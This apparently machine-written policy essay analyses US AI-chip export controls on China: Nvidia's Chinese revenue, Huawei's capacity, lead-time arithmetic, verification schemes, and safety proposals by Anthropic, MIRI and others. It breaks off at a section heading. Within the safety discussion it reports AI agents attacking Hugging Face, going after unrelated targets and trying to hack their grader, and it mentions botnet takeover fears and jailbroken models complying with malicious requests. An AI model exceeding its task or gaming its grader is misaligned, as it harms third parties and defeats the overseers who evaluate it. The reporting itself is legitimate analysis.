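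Beijing's choices lend some support to both sides. Chinese officials limited imports because they worried about relying on American technology, which suggests they think the dependence would be real. They also let some H200s in for training, presumably because they expected the chips to improve Chinese models.

### What Nvidia earned in China

The Standard reported that in August 2026 Nvidia put its revenue from chips for Chinese data centres near zero. In its results of 26 August, Nvidia (2026) also said that its forecast for the next quarter assumed no such revenue. Yet it sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in that quarter, which ended on 25 October. These figures are consistent, because the first reported H200 deliveries came in August, after the previous quarter had closed, and the forecast left out uncertain sales without ruling them out.

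Eastland says the $2.4 billion came from "less-advanced chips". These were Hopper products, which include the H200, but Financial Express notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how much came from the H200.

The revenue also gives a rough idea of how many chips China bought. Based on the server price Reuters reported, an H200 cost about $37,500 in China a year earlier, including its share of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips. The real number could be higher, since Nvidia probably charged less than the unofficial market did for a complete server. This estimate roughly fits the reports of about 10,000 chips each for several companies. If the revenue had covered the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each would have cost only $4,000, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of that stockpile as sales in the October quarter.

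Chinese sales made up only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, too little to explain why total revenue was $7.8 billion above the midpoint of the company's forecast. According to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, the forecast for the following quarter again leaves out data-centre chip revenue from China. Nvidia has now stopped the licensed shipments, so more unforecast sales there are less likely.

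These figures may leave out a larger business. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to comply with the controls. At list price, the orders were worth more than $35 billion. Some may not become sales, and large customers may pay less than list price, but the Chinese market could be worth far more to Nvidia than $2.4 billion.

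### Whether Chinese sales pay for research

Howell argues that controls slow American innovation by cutting chipmakers off from foreign revenue and capital. This would be a serious problem if companies had to cancel research for lack of money, but Nvidia's accounts suggest that it does not have to.

In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia had $115.8 billion in revenue and $9.2 billion in operating expenses, which cover research as well as sales and administration. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks, about three times its operating expenses and nearly twelve times its licensed sales to China. In September its board approved another $150 billion for buybacks. Nvidia could replace the Chinese revenue by returning slightly less to shareholders.

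The cost of designing a chip supports the same conclusion. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* estimates that designing a leading AI chip made with a 5-nanometre process costs more than $500 million, and cites projections above $700 million for 3 nanometres and below. Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in the October quarter, or about $850 million a day, so roughly one day's profit would pay for a new design.

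Nvidia would earn much more from an unrestricted Chinese market than it has from sales so far. But even $35 billion in a year would add less than 8% to its current annualized revenue, and its operating profit is already more than eight times its operating expenses. A lack of engineers, time or manufacturing capacity is more likely to limit its research than a lack of money.

Under a ban, Nvidia might replace some of its Chinese revenue by selling to other buyers. If it can sell every chip it makes, a ban mainly changes who buys them. But if it has spare capacity or older stock that nobody else wants, sales to China bring in new money. Nvidia says it never deprives American customers to serve the rest of the world, which implies that its Chinese sales mostly add to its revenue. Supporters of controls who say that chips are scarce have to accept that a ban costs Nvidia little.

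The revenue argument may be stronger for other companies than for Nvidia. Eastland reports that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. Suddenly losing that much revenue could affect its research budget. Losing Chinese sales could also matter to Nvidia if demand for AI chips fell elsewhere.

Howell also objects that the controls make engineers spend time on weaker products, which he calls "innovation in reverse". This problem would arise however much cash Nvidia had, because an engineer who adapts a chip to an export limit cannot spend those hours improving the next generation. It is specific to partial controls, since either a complete ban or unrestricted sales would end the work.

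### Whether bans build up Huawei

In December 2025 Huang told Trump and Republican senators that restricting Nvidia would only benefit Chinese companies such as Huawei. The Chinese stock market offered some support for this. Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer founded by a former Nvidia executive, had just raised 8 billion yuan in a share sale, and its shares rose about 500% on their first day of trading. Shares in another designer, Cambricon, had risen 144% in a year. CSIS adds that Beijing has used American controls to justify large investments in Moore Threads and a third company, Biren.

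Investors expected these companies to grow, but that does not show how much of the expected growth was due to the controls. During the year of Cambricon's rise, Washington banned the H20 and then allowed it again, while Beijing encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips. Demand for AI chips was also rising almost everywhere.

A more direct test is how many chips Huawei can make. No public series covers each year on the same basis, but there are several estimates:

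| Year | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 200,000 AI chips from Huawei | Attributed to Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary |
| 2026 | At most 4% of Nvidia's output by computing power | McGuire, December 2025 |
| 2026 | Less than 4% of Nvidia's output by computing power | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| 2028 or 2029 | First year in which China's own output could exceed the computing power of three million H200s | McGuire, December 2025 |

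The 2025 figure counts chips, while the others measure computing power, so they do not give a growth rate. McGuire's numbers still give a rough limit on Huawei's 2026 output. If three million H200s equal about 9% of Nvidia's production, then his 4% limit for Huawei equals about 1.3 million H200s. He set that limit by doubling the highest public estimates, so the estimates themselves imply about 670,000 at most. Even that would be a large increase on the 200,000 Huawei chips counted for 2025, each weaker than an H200. Either Huawei's production is growing fast or the 2025 figure was too low.

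A low estimate suits the department that runs the controls because it makes them look effective, while a high one helps Nvidia argue that they have failed. Huawei's past sales may overstate what Chinese factories can produce. CSIS reports allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC in Taiwan.

Howell wrote that Chinese chipmakers were "surging capacity" and would probably meet domestic demand before competing with American companies around the world, but he gave no production figures. The price of H200 servers and the orders for millions of weaker Nvidia cards suggest that Chinese supply was still well short of demand a year later. Reuters reported that no Chinese chip could yet match the H200's capabilities.

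Huawei therefore seems unlikely to lack customers. If it already sells nearly every chip it can make, gaining another Chinese customer that cannot buy from Nvidia does not increase Huawei's output this year. The ban may let Huawei charge more, and over several years the extra profit could pay for engineers and factories. That makes the protected-market argument more convincing over a decade than over a year or two. But money would not be enough if Huawei's suppliers could not get the machines they need, which is why supporters of chip controls often want tighter controls on manufacturing equipment too.

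Beijing can also protect Huawei without an American ban, as it did when it restricted the H200. Nvidia would then lose most of the market even if Washington allowed sales. An American ban affects Huawei only to the extent that Beijing would otherwise have let Nvidia in. Judging by 2026, Beijing would allow Nvidia's chips mainly for training, where Chinese companies have the fewest alternatives.

### Whether allies would buy elsewhere

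When Trump presented his AI plan in July 2025, he warned that the United States should not "force our partners into a rival technology". This objection applies mainly to rules that affect countries other than China, such as worldwide licensing or a requirement to track exported chips. It has little bearing on a ban that covers only China.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues that tracking requirements could help chipmakers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel, even if their products were no better than American ones. It cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly because they worried about American control through the aircraft's software. It also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s that gave officials a way to read users' messages. European and Asian companies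 advertised alternatives without that access.

Buyers in both comparisons had alternatives. A government that rejects the F-35 can buy a European fighter, and many companies could make encryption products without a back door. A company that wants 50,000 advanced AI chips has far fewer choices. None of the countries CSIS names has a supplier close to Nvidia's size, and Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China. Buyers may resent American rules for years before they can switch suppliers, although their resentment could help a rival raise money in the meantime.

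Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, so there is no sign of customers leaving in large numbers. But this is not a fair test of burdensome rules, because the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule before exporters had to comply with it. The licence requirements that BIS introduced in November 2026 for Southeast Asia and Brazil will give better evidence. So will Nvidia's own plan, reported by Eastland, to require specialist cloud customers outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, software that can track the location of its processors. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia may be responding to pressure from Congress, but it seems willing to risk annoying those customers.

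Some distrust would arise even without a tracking law. In July 2025, when no such law existed, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20. Washington had allowed sales of the chip to resume weeks earlier. Nvidia denied that the chip had a back door.

### The dispute over putting American buyers first

Howell's article opposes the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers buy chips first. He calls this protectionism because it would favour American buyers by rationing chips that posed no threat to national security. He also argues that there was no shortage. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had said in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. If that was right, the new paperwork would delay deliveries without helping American buyers. Sacks thought that Huawei would "fill out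 purchase orders as American companies fill out forms".

Supporters such as IFP dispute the claim about supply, partly because older and newer Nvidia chips compete for the same memory. An American company might therefore face a delay even if it did not want the model going to China. But this also suggests that a right to buy that model first is a poor remedy, because it would not help a customer waiting for a Blackwell chip while the memory went into an H200.

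The delay that worries Howell would depend on how American buyers used their right to buy first. Exporters would lose little time if Americans quickly turned down older chips, but Chinese buyers might give up if Americans could hold up each sale while they decided. Some priority for Americans is clearly compatible with exporting, since Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips under the January 2026 rule, which required it to certify that American orders would not suffer. But certifying this is easier than offering the chips to every interested American customer, so these sales do not show that the GAIN AI Act would have been harmless.

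The charge of protectionism is harder to answer. A chip that is too dangerous to sell to China does not become safer because an American customer declines to buy it. If the chip is safe to sell, national security is no reason to offer it to Americans first, unless American companies really are short of compute. Some supporters openly defend the bill as industrial policy, and Howell quotes their argument that it was time to "protect American market interests".

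### What Huang accepted in December 2026

Huang was the only witness at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls on 3 December 2026. He had returned as Nvidia's chief executive ten days earlier, and officials were investigating whether one of the company's customers had diverted chips to China. According to Freedom Bunker's *Jensen Huang Faces Senate Grilling, Admits “I Was Unfaithful To My Wife”* (2026), he argued that the United States wins when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American chips. He also said that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first and that Nvidia would comply fully with whatever policy the government chose.

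Huang accepted more of the security case than he had before. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that he told senators he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". He also called compliance with export rules essential to national security. His company was under investigation, which gave him a strong reason to sound cooperative.

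Huang had already told reporters a year earlier that Nvidia supported export control and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Yet he opposed the GAIN AI Act at the time. When Senator Jim Banks, the bill's champion, raised his opposition at the hearing, Huang said he did not know the details of the bill.

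Giving Americans the best chips first does not settle whether China may buy them later. Nvidia once sought permission to sell Blackwell chips in China, but the Trump administration never gave it. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar such sales for at least 18 months. Someone could oppose that ban and still want American companies to be served first, but serving them first would not replace the ban for anyone who wants to limit China's total compute.

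Huang also argued in December 2025 that Nvidia should offer China the most competitive chips it could, because Chinese buyers would reject degraded ones: "they won't accept that". Less than a year later, three of China's largest technology companies had reportedly ordered millions of Nvidia's weaker graphics cards, while their government was holding back the H200, which Nvidia had not weakened for the Chinese market.

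## Restricting chips to prevent an AI catastrophe

Huang and his critics in Congress disagree about how the United States should stay ahead of China. For people who fear an AI catastrophe, staying ahead matters only if it makes the catastrophe less likely. They see four ways in which restricting or tracking chips could help:

- **Misuse:** Fewer governments and groups could build systems that help with biological or cyber attacks.
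- **Loss of control:** Fewer developers could build a system that they are unable to stop.
- **Time:** The leading country could slow down to work on safety without falling behind.
- **Verification:** Governments that agreed to limit AI could check on each other by keeping track of chips.

Verification requires knowing where all large stocks of chips are, including American ones. The other arguments depend on someone having fewer chips, and in the American debate that someone is nearly always China.

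### Keeping dangerous systems out of more hands

A developer needs many chips to train a system that could help someone engineer a pathogen or break into a power grid. If export controls keep some developers from getting enough chips, fewer such systems will be available to misuse. This will make people safer only if the restricted developers are more likely than others to misuse their systems or let someone else do so, and if attackers can't get equally good help elsewhere.

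Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, has collected evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, that used a common technique for bypassing safeguards. One of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

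Anthropic competes with these companies, and a model that agrees to help with an attack may not know enough to be useful. But the gap is large, and Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, the numbers that define a model. This makes the problem harder to fix, because anyone can run a copy and remove its safeguards.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to have become more worried about open-weight models. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that the security difference between open and closed models was in some respects overblown, and that what mattered was how powerful a model was. In a July 2026 letter, he wrote that open-weight models from any country could be more dangerous than closed ones because safeguards and monitoring are hard to apply to them. *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), a Portuguese-language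 news report on the letter, describes this as secondary to his main concern, that authoritarian governments would use AI for military superiority and repression.

If the country of origin makes no difference, a ban on chip sales to China leaves much of the danger in place. Instead of training a model, an attacker can download an American or Chinese one and run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. Chip controls can help only before someone releases a capable open-weight model.

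Export controls also become less effective as training gets cheaper. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost less than $2 million in three years, which many more developers could afford. Controls can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably cannot prevent it.

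A delay is valuable if defenders use it. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. Anthropic says the Firefox web browser's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Software companies can release fixes within days. Vaccines and other defences against an engineered pathogen take much longer to develop, so an extra year would probably achieve less against that threat.

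### Fewer developers who could lose control

Any company that builds the most capable systems might lose control of one. As an illustration, if six companies each had an independent 2% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose control is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4%. If chip controls pushed one company out, that chance would fall to 9.6%. The reduction would be much larger if that company were unusually careless. If it had a 10% chance of losing control and the other five had 2% each, removing it would lower the total from 18.6% to 9.6%.

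In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could build models at or near the frontier. The argument for restricting only the Chinese company therefore depends heavily on it being less careful than the American ones. Its lack of published safety tests is some evidence of this, though it may run tests that it does not publish.

A ban on chip sales to China would not have prevented the loss-of-control incidents at American companies, including the best-known one so far. In the summer of 2026, a large group of AI agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet,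 a network of hijacked computers. He adds that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

A company that trails the leaders is also less likely to be the first to build an AI system that nobody can stop. If the danger grows with capability, most of it comes from the leading company, and the controls are meant to ensure that this company is American.

### A lead as time for safety work

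Amodei's main safety argument for the controls is that a longer lead would give the leader more time to make its AI safe. Opponents of AI safety laws often warn that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this argument is "absolutely correct", and he offered export controls as a way around the problem. With a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. It could also extend its lead by speeding up its own work, but that would leave less time for care. Holding China back widens the gap without reducing that time.

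Restricting chips can prevent an AI catastrophe only if the controls lengthen the US lead, the extra months can make American systems safer, the leading developers use them for that, and nothing goes badly wrong in China in the meantime. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks the idea of a lead is too vague, and asks which capabilities it covers, how large it must be and how long it must last. He also asks why anyone should expect the United States to keep control of an AI so powerful that it makes manufacturing, energy and alliances irrelevant. Amodei could answer that the extra months are meant to secure that control, but then the argument depends entirely on how many months there are.

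### How long a lead chips could buy

A simple calculation, intended as an illustration and not a forecast, shows how much time an advantage in compute might provide. It uses effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. A developer that halves the computation needed to train a model doubles its effective compute.

Suppose that a leading country has R times as much effective compute as a follower, and that both countries' compute grows by a factor of g each year. The follower will reach the leader's present level in ln R / ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If R = 10 and g = 5, the follower's compute grows fivefold in the first year and takes about five more months to double, so the lead is about 17 months.

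A g of 5 is close to the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute that McGuire reports. A g of 15 adds a threefold annual gain from better algorithms, a little below Amodei's guess of fourfold, which also counted better hardware.

| Leader's advantage in compute (R) | Lead if effective compute grows 5-fold a year | Lead if it grows 15-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 months | 5 months |
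| 7 times (Epoch AI's estimate for chips added since 2022) | 15 months | 9 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 10 months |

If chip sales cut the American advantage from 10 to 3, they would shorten the American lead by nine months at the slower growth rate and by about five at the faster one. Widening an already large advantage has less effect. An increase from 10 to 20 would add only five months at the slower rate and three at the faster one.

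Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It cites a study estimating that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By this formula, that advantage would give a lead of 18 months at the slower rate or 11 months at the faster. A 24-month lead, the top of Anthropic's range, would require a 25-fold advantage at the slower rate or a 225-fold advantage at the faster, so chips alone are unlikely to produce it.

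The lead also gets shorter as progress speeds up. Amodei believes that AI systems have begun to accelerate AI research. If that made effective compute grow 100-fold a year, a tenfold advantage would be worth only six months. Effective compute would still grow tenfold in those six months, so safety research might get as much done if AI sped it up equally. But passing a law or watching how people use a system over time would not speed up in the same way.

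The formula's largest omission is copying. The follower can read published research, steal the leader's model, or distil it by training its own model on the answers of the leader's. In his July letter Amodei argued that distillation takes far less compute than training from scratch, and so lets China build better models than its chips would normally allow. Chip controls may still limit distillation a little because, according to Anthropic, it requires some minimum amount of compute. The formula also treats each country as a single developer, but several competing companies share the American chips, while the Chinese government could concentrate a smaller stock on one project.

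Measured gaps are mostly shorter than the table suggests. A sevenfold advantage should give a lead of nine to 15 months. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Anthropic wrote in May that the best American systems were at least several months ahead. Copying probably explains part of the shortfall, and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad may also contribute.

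But the formula can also underestimate the American lead. Amodei judged in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 model came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. He guessed that major American companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, which would give them a lead of three to eight months under the formula.

### What Amodei has asked of chip policy

Amodei has done more than anyone to connect the controls with AI safety, but his first argument for them, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, was about power. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and to arrive most probably in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, the United States and China would both have such systems, and China might take the lead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it could not, only the United States and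 its allies would have them, and their temporary lead might become lasting because AI systems can help build better AI systems.

He asked Washington to enforce the controls well, close their loopholes and ban the H20, which was still legal to sell. A footnote gives the goal as preventing China and other authoritarian countries "from gaining military dominance". The essay doesn't mention loss of control or time for safety work, so it belongs with the competitiveness framing. Weeks later, he told ChinaTalk about the two-year lead and the six months of safety work. He said he had long thought it important to keep the United States ahead, but had not talked about it before.

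Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) covers a much wider range of dangers, including AI systems that turn on people, terrorists who use AI to build weapons, and governments that use it to seize power. Semafor summarised its advice as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Amodei also called for stricter export controls than he had a year earlier. He wanted the United States to sell China no chips, chip-making tools or data centres, and said this was perhaps the most important single step it could take. He compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

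He listed this request among the defences against governments that seize power, not those against AI systems that escape control. But when he discussed the same ideas with the news site Axios, he tied it to all the dangers. In remarks that Finviz reproduced, he said that cutting off the supply of chips "gives us the time and the buffer to deal with these dangers properly".

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, made the slowdown its main proposal. Amodei asked developers first to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, then to agree on limits to the pace of progress within democratic countries, and finally to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

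The chip controls are meant to keep China from overtaking while this happens. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* (2026), Amodei asked policymakers not to sell China advanced chips, to crack down on smuggling and to stop unauthorised distillation. He wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) also lists restrictions on chip-making equipment and better protection against model theft.

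In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the United States should pursue safety talks with China while "holding the line on export controls". He also outlines a law with risk assessments, testing, resident evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. His reasons for chip controls have changed much more since 2025 than the controls he asks for.

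### Whether anyone would spend the lead on safety

Chip controls give whoever is ahead more time, but do not require them to use it for safety. The United States has been ahead since the controls began, yet Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026. His partial defence is that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. If he is right, that the United States did not use its lead to slow down in earlier years is only weak evidence of what it will do now.

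A more lasting problem is that the country holds the lead, but companies make most of the decisions. A 17-month lead over China does not help an American company whose American rival is a few weeks behind. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a few unregulated companies racing for market share and investors' money, with Anthropic currently winning. He doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei also thinks the companies need outside help, since some agreements between them would be legally difficult without government support. He told ChinaTalk that American companies, unlike two rival states, can at least all be governed by one law.

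The government has shown little interest in such a law. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) reports that President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's September essay, and has also said "Whoever wins AI, wins". An official who believes that will probably treat a longer lead as a reason to keep going, and a company might too. In the favourable scenario in Anthropic's *2028*, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing. Anthropic says this would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but the scenario doesn't include anyone slowing down.

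There are some signs that companies would use the time. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company endorsed Amodei's September essay within two days. Anthropic has since begun working with resident evaluators, and Amodei says that it has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. These steps are a much smaller sacrifice than a six-month delay, however, and Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting training. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that even Anthropic's best safety practices are "woefully inadequate", so an American company that won the race and then set the standard would not have solved the problem.

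The New Indian Express points out that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These aims are compatible if the lead is long enough. Under the formula, a leader with ten times the compute and fivefold annual growth could use six months of its lead to slow down and still be 11 months ahead. With three times the compute and 15-fold annual growth, it would fall behind after five months.

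The leader would also recover some of that time afterwards if it kept buying chips during a slowdown, because it could use them to move ahead again when it resumed. But that would involve a sudden jump in capability, which a cautious developer would want to avoid.

No one has said when the US should start using its lead over China to slow down AI development. A country that wants its lead to be "as large as possible" always has a reason to wait, and its companies could cite competition from China however far behind China was. The safety argument for controls would be much more believable if the US committed to slowing down at a stated level of capability, whatever China was doing. The speed limits that Amodei proposed in November come closest to such a commitment, but they are not yet law.

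### Tracking chips to verify an agreement

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want proof that the other was complying. Chips are easier to track than researchers or algorithms because few factories can make them, and a large training run needs thousands of them in data centers that use a lot of electricity.

Manufacturers could report every chip they made and who bought it. Owners could register large clusters, and inspectors could visit to count the chips. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally record a snapshot of the model it was training, and that the developer give inspectors a history of the training run. The inspectors would then check whether the snapshots fitted the history. They would need to examine only a sample of chips, because a large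 run occupies many chips for a long time and the sample would probably include some of them.

Using chips to enforce limits on AI works only if dangerous systems need large clusters, inspectors can find nearly all of those clusters, and governments let them in. The New Indian Express doubts that anyone could verify a limit on the pace of AI development. Amodei's model is the SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles, but satellites could count missiles. A data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. This is a good objection to monitoring from a distance. Shavit's method avoids it by using records from inside the data centre, though few governments have ever given a rival that much access to something so valuable.

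China's first response to Amodei's plan was also hostile. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, as calling the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

Export controls help only partly with verification. Licences and exporters' records show where some chips went, but they don't cover the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably taken into China, or the chips that Huawei makes. For verification, a chip that Nvidia sells openly to a registered Chinese data centre may be safer than a smuggled one. Someone who cares mainly about verification could therefore prefer tracked sales to a ban.

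### MIRI's plan for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has some of the most detailed plans for such an agreement. Its researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's. They think an American lead gives no protection, because an American system would be as deadly as a Chinese one.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher argue that governments should build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Scher and other MIRI researchers then drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is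 less than leading developers already use. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility.

The treaty would also ban some research, because better algorithms would otherwise gradually make the limit on training ineffective. If efficiency improved fourfold a year, after three years a training run at the limit could achieve what would once have taken 64 times as much compute. But research is much harder to monitor than chips, since a small team can develop an idea with little equipment. The drafters accept that future advances could weaken their treaty and that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

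This plan would restrict American data centres as tightly as Chinese ones. It would still need export controls, but these would apply to countries outside the agreement, and China would help enforce them. A unilateral American ban is at most a substitute until the agreement takes effect.

### "Superintelligence Strategy" and the danger of a large lead

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a less drastic approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They expect that if the United States or China tried to build a system that would let it dominate everyone else, the other would sabotage the project, at first through cyberattacks and perhaps later by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after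 the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope the threat will deter both countries from trying.

If they are right, pursuing the lasting American dominance that Amodei described in January 2025 is dangerous, because China might attack before the United States achieved it. The United States might be able to keep a moderate lead, but nobody knows how large that lead could grow before Beijing felt threatened.

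The paper's chip policy is aimed mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors. It proposes that governments account for AI chips much as they account for enriched uranium, by knowing where the chips are, licensing their movement and building in features that help detect diversion. The United States and China could both support this, since neither wants a terrorist group to have AI that can design a pathogen. The paper also argues on competitiveness grounds that the United States should manufacture more AI chips at home, because a Chinese attack on Taiwan could cut off the US supply.

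This part of the plan gives little support to a general ban on sales to China, because chips can be kept from terrorists while still being sold to companies such as Alibaba. It also has the same weakness as other efforts to prevent misuse, since an attacker with an open-weight model needs few chips. The deterrent depends on whether each government can tell how close its rival is to a decisive system, and whether both have the same idea of what would justify an attack. A government that misjudged its rival's progress might bomb a data centre that was training an ordinary model.

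## Why some who fear catastrophe object to the controls

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that a country might attack a rival that came close to dominating it through AI. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe worry that restricting chip sales to China makes such a war, or a loss of control over AI, more likely, even if it also keeps the United States ahead.

Other critics object to the story that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence and that the winner will dominate the loser. Politicians often use this story to justify the controls, but people can reject the story and still support the controls. The MIRI researchers want every country to stop racing, yet their treaty would still keep chips from countries that refused to join. David Sacks wanted to win the race by selling more chips.

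### How controls could harden the rivalry

In a security dilemma, one country protects itself in a way that makes another feel threatened, the other responds, and both end up less safe. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that competition over technology is especially prone to this.

Chip controls might eventually make both governments afraid to slow down AI development for safety. If the United States restricts sales because it fears what the Chinese army could do with AI, Chinese officials cannot be sure that the aim is so limited. They might spend more on AI and domestic chips in case the United States is trying to hold back their whole economy. American officials might then see that spending as a threat and tighten the controls.

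There is good evidence that Beijing sees American technology policy as hostile. In July 2023, nine months after the controls began, China's ambassador Zhang Jun complained to the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing other countries' progress. It is less clear that the controls made China compete harder, because it already wanted to lead in AI. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Abiri also quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to take the high ground in core AI technologies. The controls have probably done more to make China's need for its own chips urgent than to make it want to lead.

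American policy doesn't fit the pattern of a spiral well either. The US government twice loosened its limits on chip sales to China in the second half of 2025, while China was still building up its chip industry, whereas a spiral would have led it to keep tightening them.

### Whether controls make a safety agreement harder

If Chinese officials think the controls are meant to hold China back, they may think the same of any American proposal to limit AI. They would then refuse inspections, and neither side would trust an agreement without them. The Global Times saw Amodei's September plan, which called for both a slowdown and a ban on chip sales, as an attempt to hold China back.

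The controls could also make American officials less interested in an agreement, because officials who think the controls are working have less reason to negotiate. According to Abiri, Washington has rejected a global pause and strict international caps because authoritarian rivals would ignore them, and has instead backed chip controls and voluntary pacts with allies.

The compute gap could make China more or less willing to accept a deal, depending on the terms. China has far less compute than the United States, so a freeze on new chips would lock in its disadvantage. A cap on the largest training runs would appeal more to Beijing because it would bind American companies first.

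The controls have not stopped China from discussing AI safety. In November 2023, two weeks after BIS tightened the rules, China took part in an international AI safety summit in Britain. But Abiri points out that the only firm commitment in the summit's declaration was to meet again.

The Cold War is a more encouraging precedent. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the years when the two superpowers negotiated limits on their missiles. But those restrictions covered many goods, while the chip controls target what an AI agreement would probably limit. Beijing might therefore demand an end to the controls as part of any deal, which Moscow had less reason to do.

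### Whether controls raise the stakes over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, where TSMC makes its chips, as its own territory. As long as Chinese companies can buy those chips, a war that destroyed the factories would hurt them too. By limiting these sales, the controls give China less reason to avoid such a war.

Suppose that factories in Taiwan make 20 units of compute a year for American customers and six for Chinese customers, and that factories in China make one more unit for Chinese customers. If a war stopped production in Taiwan, China would lose six of its seven units. If the controls had already ended Chinese purchases from Taiwan, China would lose none, while the United States would still lose 20. Beijing might then see a blockade as a way to stop an American lead from growing.

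The arithmetic is sound, but there is little evidence that chip supplies strongly influence Beijing's decisions about Taiwan. China's claim to the island is far older than the AI industry, and a war would endanger much more than China's chip supply. Beijing has also chosen to limit its own imports of the H200, so it is unlikely to keep the peace for the sake of such chips.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026) think that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war, but they blame the race and the tensions it worsens, not the controls. The argument about chips becomes more convincing if both governments believe that AI will decide which of them dominates the other, because only then would a few years of lost chip production seem worth a war.

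### A chip supply that only Beijing can count

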